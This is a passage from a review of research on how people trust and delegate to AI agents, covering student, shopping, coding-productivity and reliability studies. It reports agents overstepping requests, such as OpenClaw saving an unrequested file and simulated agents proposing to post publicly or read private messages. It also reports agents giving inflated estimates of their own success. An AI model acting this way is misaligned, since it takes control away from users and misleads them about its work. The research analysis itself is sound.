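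OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them. This is a purer example because a student could object to the extra file without doubting the schedule. But average trust on this task was 3.85, about the same as on the others, so an unrequested action that did no harm seems to have had little effect on trust.

These comments may also exaggerate participants' regret, because the researchers asked after each task what was most confusing or risky about it, which invites criticism even from people who are broadly satisfied. The numerical ratings do not have this problem, and they also show that participants strongly wanted to be asked before the agent sent an email.

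### Which of these preferences are rational?

The reasoning behind the delegation threshold, which rises with the harm an error does, also shows when it is worth having the agent ask before it acts. Suppose OpenClaw gets both emails and file searches right 90% of the time. A correct result is worth 10, a bad email to a professor −190, and a wrong search result −5. Reading a request and deciding on it takes effort, which counts as −2, and a student who reads the drafts catches 80% of the bad ones.

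- **Sending the email unseen** loses 10 on average (9 − 19).
- **Reading the draft first** gains 3.2. The good emails still bring in 9, the bad ones that slip through cost 3.8, and the reading costs 2.
- **Being asked before the file search** costs 2 and can save at most 0.5, because errors in the search cost only 0.5 on average.

A student who considers the agent equally reliable at both tasks should therefore want to be asked about the email but not about the search. The large gap between 4.65 and the other ratings could be entirely rational even if students trust the agent equally with every task.

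It is also reasonable for students not to want the agent to ask them before it runs the submission check, because the agent only reads files and the student still takes the riskier step of submitting the assignment. The important step for the student is checking the result, and the ratings for that are harder to defend. The wish to check was 3.35 for the submission check and 3.45 for the file search, although submitting the wrong version could hurt a student's grade and opening the file takes a minute. The students wrote that they would double-check the submission themselves, so the rating may understate what they would do.

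Lower trust in the email task could be justified if OpenClaw was worse at emails, as the success ratings suggest. It could also be justified if the agent sent a message without showing it to the user, because that is evidence about how the agent works and may handle the next email. The higher stakes of the task would not justify lower trust on their own.

Pochampally and colleagues describe trust as "calibrated" per task, meaning that it varied between tasks. Their study cannot show that trust matched OpenClaw's reliability, because they did not report an independent count of its errors and each student saw only one attempt at each task. Their results fit the idea that trust depends on perceived risk, but the evidence is indirect, since the students described risks in their comments rather than rating them.

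### Do larger studies agree?

No factorial study of users has yet separated irreversibility from visibility, but larger studies have compared many kinds of action. In one, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

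One group of 34 participants had to approve or deny every action. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, the lowest approval rate of the seven actions. This fits the idea that people are wary of actions others can see, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which also involves another person and can't be undone. Permanently deleting an old timesheet had a 35% approval rate, the same as reading private messages or recent bank transactions, even though reading them changes nothing.

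Irreversibility and visibility are therefore not enough to predict what people will refuse. The likely harm seems to matter as well. An unnecessary call to an airport does almost no harm, while strangers can learn from a public post that a home is empty. The seven actions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of harm, and none had real consequences for the participants.

Software practitioners make some of the same distinctions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. These answers support the idea that reversibility affects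 trust, and they show that people can worry about an action even when it isn't visible to others.

The practitioners were strictest about privacy. Of those surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. The student experiment could not have shown this reluctance, because its documents were invented. People may be less strict in practice than they say. In Yan's simulation, about a third of those who decided on every action let the agent read private messages it did not need, although they were not the practitioners surveyed and the messages were not real.

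*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result for email. In this survey, 289 American adults said how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 tasks in total. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional tasks or those involving physical or mental health.

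The two results are compatible, because people can want an agent to do most of the work on an email without wanting it to send the email unseen. The students were also reacting to a specific experience, while the survey described hypothetical agents. When Wheeler and colleagues asked an open question about how the AI should do the task, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. People may not think to ask for a preview until an agent has sent something without showing it to them first.

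### Rules for each kind of action

If users want to be asked about some actions but not others, they could set a rule for each kind, as Pochampally and colleagues recommend. Current products offer less choice, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 papers and open-source systems that also looked at commercial agents. These commercial agents tend to offer only constant permission requests or automated AI checks that users cannot always control.

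People already make informal rules about what an agent may do without asking. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can act, describes a user who lets her companion do most things freely but makes it ask for confirmation at the end of a takeaway order. She felt close to the companion but still wanted to approve spending.

Yan tested formal rules with another group of 35 participants. Before the simulated day began, each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They treated spending, sending and deleting almost the same, with 29 to 31 participants choosing "ask" for each. They were stricter about private information, for which 10 chose "never".

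The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. Most of the unwanted actions that went through had triggered an "ask" rule, and the user approved them when prompted. Before the simulation, users had judged examples of similar actions. Of the 56 proposals that matched an earlier "never" but came up under an "ask" rule, they approved 24. The two groups differed in more than the rules, so the experiment doesn't prove that setting rules made people more lenient. But it does show that people who want to be asked may still approve actions they said they would refuse, so wanting approval prompts doesn't mean the prompts will catch errors.

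An agent could instead judge for itself when to ask, but its judgement may not match what users care about. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten language models pairs of short scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the result visible to other people had almost no effect. The irreversibility comparison is imperfect because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

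The models also asked permission less often when carrying out a task than when only judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. Written rules worked much better. When a policy stated what required permission, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time, though only in simple test cases. A student who wants to see every email before it goes out would therefore do better to state that as a rule than to rely on the agent to ask.

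## How much buying authority people would give a shopping agent

A user setting a spending rule for an agent has to decide whether the agent may choose what to buy and whether it may pay without asking. An agent can have either permission without the other. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. The customer chose the item, so the agent only pays. An agent that picks a hotel and waits for the customer to approve the payment has only the permission to choose. Surveys of shoppers often cover different combinations of the two permissions, which explains some of the differences in their results.

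### Four surveys, four questions

*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries for the consultancy Accenture. About a third (32%) would ask an agent to choose a purchase within limits such as a budget, but would check the choice before approving payment. Only 9% would let the agent both choose and pay within such limits. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies.

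The marketing agency Croud (2026) reported a much higher figure, with 69% of the 2,000 US consumers it surveyed open to AI buying something without their explicit approval. Then in November, IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026) reported European research for Signicat, a company that sells digital identity checks, in which 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them.

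IT-Online reports that 65% of respondents welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms, but it gives no sample size. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* reports the same figure from a Signicat survey of 4,050 consumers in nine European markets, so the two articles probably describe the same survey.

| Source | Sponsor's business | Sample | Date | What respondents would allow | Result |
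|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Consulting | 25,590 in 16 countries | January 2026 | Agent chooses and pays within limits | 9% |
| Gartner | Research and advice | 322 in the US | January 2026 | AI makes the purchase decision in a given category | At most 11% |
| Croud | Marketing | 2,000 in the US | Published July 2026 | AI buys without approval in at least one category | 69% |
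| IT-Online | Identity checks | Probably 4,050 in Europe | Probably August 2026 | AI makes a small purchase | 19% |

Both 69% figures could be true of the same population, although they seem to conflict. That would require at least 38% of people to be uncomfortable with AI purchases in general but still accept them in some category. For example, someone might dislike the idea but not mind an agent reordering bin bags.

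### Why the results are so far apart

Most of the gap between Croud and the others comes from the words "at least one category". Croud asked about ten categories, and the share who would let an agent buy without approval ranged from 21% for new insurance to 27% for subscriptions. The average was 24%, about a third of the headline figure. Adding categories to the list can raise, but not lower, the share of people who accept at least one. If a different 7% of people accepted each of the ten categories, 70% would accept at least one.

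Even that average is more than twice what Accenture (9%) and Gartner (at most 11%) found. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Gartner's survey, because with a random sample of 322, the margin of error on its 11% would be only about 3.4 points. Croud's report describes the 50% who would delegate three or more categories as a share of consumers on one page and of AI users on another. ConsumerAffairs also noted that Croud's press release gave no margin of error or detailed survey dates.

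Leaving some respondents out of the calculation can also raise a result. *From Assistive to Agentic AI*, a PYMNTS report that draws on a survey of 2,299 US adults, found that 49% of interested consumers would delegate both routine and large purchases to an agent. If 69% of people are interested, as they were for grocery shopping, that is about 34% of everyone. Another PYMNTS report, *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*, found that only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own.

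Sponsors also benefit from certain answers. Croud sells a tool that tracks how brands appear in AI recommendations, and its report urges brands to prepare for customers who delegate. Signicat sells ways to verify who is behind a transaction, so it benefits when consumers worry. But two British surveys suggest that the sponsor's business doesn't fully explain why results differ. Adyen and ACI Worldwide both sell payment technology, and each paid for a survey of about 2,000 UK adults. The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* reports that almost half of Adyen's respondents would trust AI to shop for them and make the payment. *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only 19% of ACI's respondents trust AI assistants to make everyday purchasing decisions.

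A single survey can also give both a high and a low figure. Accenture's report opens with the finding that 74% of people would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. However, someone may trust the agent more than a friend and still not want either to spend their money. In the same survey, 9% would let an agent choose and pay, which is a better guide to how much authority people would grant.

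### Where the surveys agree

In all of the surveys that asked about both, more people accepted help with shopping than would hand over the purchase. In Gartner's survey, 31% of respondents would let AI narrow the choices for household supplies, but at most 11% would let it decide in any category. In every category on Croud's list, more people would use AI checkout with their approval than without it. For household essentials, the shares were 40% and 26%. Differences in wording between surveys cannot explain this pattern, because it appears within each one.

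People are also more willing to let AI spend small amounts than large ones. In the Signicat research, 19% would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with a high-value one. *Ecommpay report key takeaways* (Albu, 2026) describes a survey for a payments company of more than 1,750 people in five European countries. Of those surveyed, 44.3% would limit an agent's spending to €100 or less, and 6% would let it spend more than €500.

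The evidence on repeated purchases is weaker. In Accenture's survey, 12.5% of respondents would let an agent handle recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities on its own, compared with 8.6% for routine groceries and household goods and 7.0% for travel. Croud's respondents were slightly more willing to delegate insurance renewals (24%) than new insurance (21%). An insurance policy can cost far more than a week's groceries, so low prices cannot fully explain which purchases people would delegate.

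A low price alone doesn't make people much more willing to delegate a purchase either. Accenture found almost no difference between snacks, alcohol and takeaways (8.2%) and beauty, fashion and electronics (8.1%). In Croud's survey, travel and household essentials tied at 26%. People probably prefer to delegate repeat purchases because they have already chosen the product or provider, which leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong. Familiarity with AI may help too, since Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it. They also wanted more automation where they expected to save money.

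### What people say they would do after a costly mistake

For Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, the identity-verification company Sumsub commissioned a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. If an agent made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date, 14% said they would stop using it entirely, 55% would keep it for non-financial tasks, and 31% would continue using it for everything and treat the mistake as user error.

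Blackbox's survey and ACI's British survey found fairly similar reactions to an agent's mistakes. In ACI's survey, 60% said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake. In Blackbox's, 69% would stop using an agent for shopping, either by giving it up entirely (14%) or by restricting it to non-financial tasks (55%). Blackbox concludes that trust adjusts after a mistake and does not collapse, but its respondents could keep the agent for other tasks, an option that makes little sense for an agent that only shops.

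It can be reasonable to stop letting an agent make purchases but keep using it for other work, since an agent needs a higher success rate where errors do more harm. How much one mistake should change a user's opinion depends on the agent's record. One error after 50 correct bookings is consistent with a success rate of about 98%, but an error on the first booking gives the user much more reason to doubt the agent. The example does not specify a record, so respondents may have imagined different ones.

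These answers are stated intentions. Someone who actually loses the price of a hotel room may be angrier than she expected, or she may return to the agent after a week because booking by hand is tedious or the hotel refunded her. The answer chosen by the 31% who would carry on also attributed the loss to user error, so people who would carry on while blaming the agent had no obvious answer to choose. The survey can't show how many people would change what they let the agent do, or for how long.

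It also assumes that the user notices the mistake. A wrong hotel date is hard to miss on arrival, but the user may never notice that the agent overpaid for a purchase.

### Delegating real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegation with real money and goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Each agent had a $100 budget, which the employee later received as a gift card, plus whatever the agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent, so a bad purchase reduced what the employee took home.

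Before trading began, each employee told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. After that, they could not intervene or approve deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In a later survey, 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

The experiment also tested whether people could tell a better agent from a worse one. Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated ones. In two of these, it randomly gave each employee either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these two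 markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that chance could easily produce.

Second-hand goods have no fixed price, so a difference of a few dollars is hard to spot. Still, participants rated the results of all four markets without knowing which one was real. Their satisfaction was therefore a poor measure of how well the agent had bargained, and the same may be true of shoppers who judge an agent by whether its purchases seem fair.

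This experiment deserves more weight than the surveys as evidence of what people will do, because the participants accepted binding deals without a final check. It cannot show how many people would do the same, since the participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. Everyone also delegated on the same terms, so the experiment could not show how much authority each person would have been willing to give.

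A laboratory study can measure both what people believe about an agent and what they delegate to it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) had 296 people delegate choices between lotteries to AI agents, with a bonus that depended on the outcome. They chose whether to instruct the agent in words or let it learn from their past choices, and guessed how many of their own choices each kind of agent would predict correctly. Comparing these guesses with the agents' actual scores directly tests how well calibrated people's beliefs are. A similar shopping study could let people set an agent's spending limit and then count its wrong purchases.

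*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes shoppers' use of agent checkout on shopping platforms as limited so far, and notes that agents complete only a fraction of realistic web transactions. Low uptake fits the lower survey figures better than Croud's 69%, but it may also reflect services that are hard to find or do not work well.

### What spending caps and cancellation windows do

Spending caps and cancellation windows reduce the loss from a shopping agent's error, but they don't make errors less likely. Amazon, for example, gives customers 24 hours to cancel an automatic purchase.

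Suppose an agent gets 5 orders in 100 wrong. Each correct order is worth $10 to the user, and each wrong order wastes $400 without a cap or $50 with a cap. With a cancellation window, the user notices half of the wrong orders in time and gets the money back.

| Safeguard | Wrong orders in 100 | Loss from wrong orders | Net value of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $2,000 | −$1,050 |
| $50 cap | 5 | $250 | $700 |
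| $50 cap and cancellation window | 5 | $125 | $825 |

The cap lowers the delegation threshold, the success rate the agent needs, from about 98% to 83%. This makes delegating a good decision instead of a bad one, although the agent's reliability hasn't changed.

A cap on each order still lets losses add up, since twenty wrong orders at $50 waste $1,000. A weekly or monthly cap limits the total. Neither cap protects against harm that has little to do with price, such as damage to a boiler from a cheap replacement part.

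A cancellation window helps only if the user checks the order in time. Within 24 hours, she can see from the confirmation that the agent bought the wrong item, but she may not find out that a jacket fits badly until it arrives. Returns cover some of the problems she finds later. In Croud's survey, 23% said easy returns would encourage them to delegate to an agent, slightly more than the 20% who named perfect accuracy.

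In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent stayed within its budget but bought him the same model of snowboard that he already owned. The budget limited what the duplicate could cost, but it didn't keep the agent from buying something he didn't need. A chance to cancel would probably have helped, because he would have recognised the mistake at once.

Some errors are harder to recognise. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found in experiments that superficial cues easily sway shopping agents' choices. An agent may therefore choose a worse product that fits the user's budget and does not look wrong in the confirmation.

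This helps explain another result from ACI's survey, in which 69% did not trust AI even when it followed rules they had set. An agent can obey a spending rule and still buy badly. But The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 42% of 2,026 US adults said being able to reverse mistakes would increase their trust. Reversibility is a good reason to let an agent buy more, though it doesn't make the agent more likely to choose well.

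## What developers believe about coding agents and what tests measure

Shoppers rarely find out whether an agent did better than they would have done themselves. Researchers can time programming work, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared what programmers believed about AI tools with how long their work took. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

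### Twenty percent faster, or nineteen percent slower

Each developer listed real jobs from their project, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. The 246 jobs they completed took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used early-2025 Claude models and Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can edit files and run commands.

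The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, with or without AI). But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to see from experience because nobody does the same job both with and without it. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing output. They may have felt they were working faster because they were typing less.

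The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the time saving the developers believed in.

The trial measured speed and not trust, but the two are connected through how much developers rely on the AI. The developers were free not to use it, and Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about its usefulness and its low reliability among five likely causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Still, some developers found the work less effortful with AI, and a person may reasonably choose an easier way of working even if it takes longer.

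### What the follow-up changed

The 19% slowdown was measured with earlier AI tools, not current agents. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New developers took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

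METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but cannot tell by how much.

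This kind of selection can make an accurate belief look false. Suppose a programmer's jobs all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. She saves 25% overall. If she keeps the jobs that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers will measure no saving, and her claim of 25% will look inflated. But her refusal to do those jobs by hand only shows that she expects AI to save time, as the developers in the first study also did.

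According to an automated summary, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the new data, found an overall speed-up of 6%, while developers reported much larger speed-ups. The gap between belief and measurement may therefore have persisted, but some of it could now come from how the speed-up was measured.

### Relying on a tool without trusting it

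Most programmers use AI, but few trust it unconditionally. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest annual survey. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% of respondents use coding assistants or agents and 17.2% use no AI tools. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions.

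In the previous year's survey, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% the year before, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The new figures are conditional, so they don't show whether trust has risen or fallen since. Use is also difficult to compare. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 78.5% used AI tools at least occasionally, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the question changed in 2026. It also notes that Stack Overflow recruits its volunteer respondents mainly through its own channels.

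*AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site @IT, reports a similar contrast in a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. The survey was done for Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. It found that 72% used AI coding tools daily, but 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Full trust is a demanding standard, so the 96% would include a programmer who thinks 95% of the code works.

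It makes sense to use a tool one doesn't trust if checking its work is much cheaper than doing the work. Suppose a job takes *T* minutes by hand, instructing the agent and checking the result takes *v* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the programmer redoes every failed job herself, she spends *v* + (1 − *p*) × *T* minutes on average. The agent saves time when this is less than *T*, that is, when

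*p* > *v* / *T*.

If a one-hour job takes 6 minutes to delegate and check, an agent has to succeed more than 10% of the time to save time. An agent that succeeds half the time brings the average to 36 minutes, counting the time to do failed jobs by hand. If delegating and checking take 45 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time, and one that succeeds half the time raises the average to 75 minutes. A programmer can therefore use an agent all day while expecting half its answers to be wrong, as long as she can quickly tell which ones are.

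Checking an agent's work after it finishes suits programming, because a developer can run automatic tests and restore an earlier version of a file. It works less well for email, which the user has to read before it is sent.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If the agent fails 30% of the time and the programmer misses one failure in five, 6% of the jobs are delivered with errors. The programmer also has to remember to check, and only 48% of the developers in Sonar's survey said they always did so before committing code (saving it to the project's history). Skipping the check may be fine for a throwaway prototype, but 58% used AI for mission-critical services. The survey answers don't show whether the same people skipped checks on those services. Records of how developers supervise Claude Code are better evidence of what they let through.

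Developers also report that checking takes up some of the time they save. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the software company JetBrains, reports that 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, while 58% said they spent more time reviewing AI output. The 76% figure is weak evidence that the respondents were faster, because it relies on the same kind of self-assessment that developers in METR's trial got wrong.

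Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% considered AI solutions at least slightly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, because the comparison depends on the developer's skill as well as the agent's.

### Five hours or twenty-seven minutes

How much trust agents deserve depends on their reliability, which is hard to judge from a single success rate without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR's time horizon accounts for difficulty by defining a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers give a model many tasks of known length and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

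On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is therefore almost 11 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

If success follows the S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR fits to the logarithm of task length, the two figures also give rough estimates for tasks of other lengths. The model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person about 7 minutes. The 7-minute estimate is the least certain because it lies furthest outside the range of the two figures.

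A demonstration usually shows one success. Someone who watches Opus 4.5 finish a five-hour job may not realise that it fails at such jobs about half the time. A presenter who made three independent attempts would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one success to show. A business that needs work done right at least 80% of the time would have to limit Opus 4.5 to tasks of under half an hour. Even then, one in five would fail, and using the work unchecked would be acceptable only if an error loses less than four times what a success gains.

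These lengths are out of date for the strongest agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. Later 50% figures were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the old 27 minutes, because the models or the tasks differ. A user who wants dependable work needs the 80% horizon for the same model, measured on the same tasks.

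A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether trying the same task again would give the same result. The model might succeed at every five-hour task half the time, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest.

### Succeeding every time

To tell these cases apart, researchers repeat each task. The measure pass^*k* ("pass hat *k*") is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts. The more familiar pass@*k* is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

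pass^*k* = *p*^*k* (*p* multiplied by itself *k* times) and pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9 to the eighth power). To have a 90% chance of eight successes, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of at least one success but only a 34% chance of getting all three right. The 97% figure is useful to someone who can try several times and pick the best result, but an airline whose agent handles three passengers needs the 34% figure.

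Real attempts at a task are not independent, because some causes of failure persist from one attempt to the next, such as an ambiguous instruction, a broken tool or a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks, independently on every attempt, while another always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the tenth. Both average a 90% success rate, but the first has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row at any given task, while the second always does so at nine of the ten tasks.

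*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, found such repeated failures. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right. Agents that rarely succeed could produce this result even if their failures were independent, so it doesn't show whether they were. In another group, however, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 scores, meaning that whenever it got a task right once, it got it right all three times.

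A user can learn more easily from repeated failures than from random ones. She can give the second agent the nine tasks it handles and do the tenth herself. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none, which would help her. But asking the second agent to retry the tenth task wastes time, and so does asking it to check its answer if the same gap in knowledge affects the check. Its success at the other nine also gives her no warning that it will fail the tenth.

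Few published results include this information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only the average success rate, often from a single run. It describes an experiment in which agents attempted each of 500 tasks ten times.

### More accurate, but only slightly more consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. It ran each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which covers general assistance such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

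The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Five failures also score 1, so the score measures whether the user can expect the same outcome again, good or bad.

Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Many models could also succeed at a request but fail when the researchers rephrased it. They handled technical faults better, such as a tool that returned an error. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none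 in general assistance.

This makes it harder for a user to learn from experience. An agent that cancels a subscription correctly today may fail tomorrow because she words the request differently. She might conclude that the agent has become worse, even though its average success rate hasn't changed.

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks and, within each set, one way of connecting each model to its tools, so a different setup could give different scores. They point out that reliability matters less when a person reviews the output before it takes effect, which they think helped coding assistants spread despite their errors. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

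### What an agent's stated confidence is worth

Users would need less consistency from an agent if it could warn them when it had probably failed. Researchers test this by asking the agent to estimate its probability of success and comparing the estimates with the results. The agent's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gave an 80% chance.

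To help users find failures, these ratings must discriminate as well as be calibrated, meaning that successes must get higher ratings than failures. Calibration alone isn't enough because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average success rate for every task. Lee and See's "resolution" is similar to discrimination, but it is a property of a user's trust.

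In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models carried out software tasks, then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three estimates were more than twice the actual success rate. Across all models and methods of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A user who accepted every result with an estimate that high would therefore have an overreliance rate of 62%. A more critical style of review reduced the share of failed tasks with high estimates from 72% to 45%.

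Rabanser and colleagues report a more positive result, finding that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude. Task difficulty may explain some of the difference. A model that always estimates its chance of success at around 70% will look well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time, and badly overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time. Discrimination, which measures whether a model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, had improved in customer service but not in general assistance, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

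Errors in a test can also make agents look overconfident. An earlier study had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' calibration was much better on these tasks, because the full set had counted some correct, confident answers as wrong.

Overconfidence has several possible causes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent asked to rate an action it has already chosen tends to justify it. This cannot fully explain the problem, because the software reviewers were also overconfident and were not in the middle of the task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search make agents overconfident, and linked this to the unreliable information that searches return.

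Even inflated confidence ratings can help a user decide what to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking. A programmer who has time to review 20 of an agent's 100 changes could start with the 20 lowest-rated ones, without taking a 90% rating to mean a 90% chance of success. Testing whether such ratings are accurate does not measure whether people use them well.

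## What users' approval of Claude Code's actions catches

Usage records from Claude Code give some indication of how closely people supervise coding agents at work. They show when users let Claude Code act without asking, when they stop it and how they answer its permission prompts. Benchmarks measure how often agents succeed, and surveys measure what programmers think of them, but neither measures supervision. Anthropic published two sets of figures from Claude Code's usage records in 2026.

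### More auto-approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, while those who had reached 750 sessions ran over 40% that way.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

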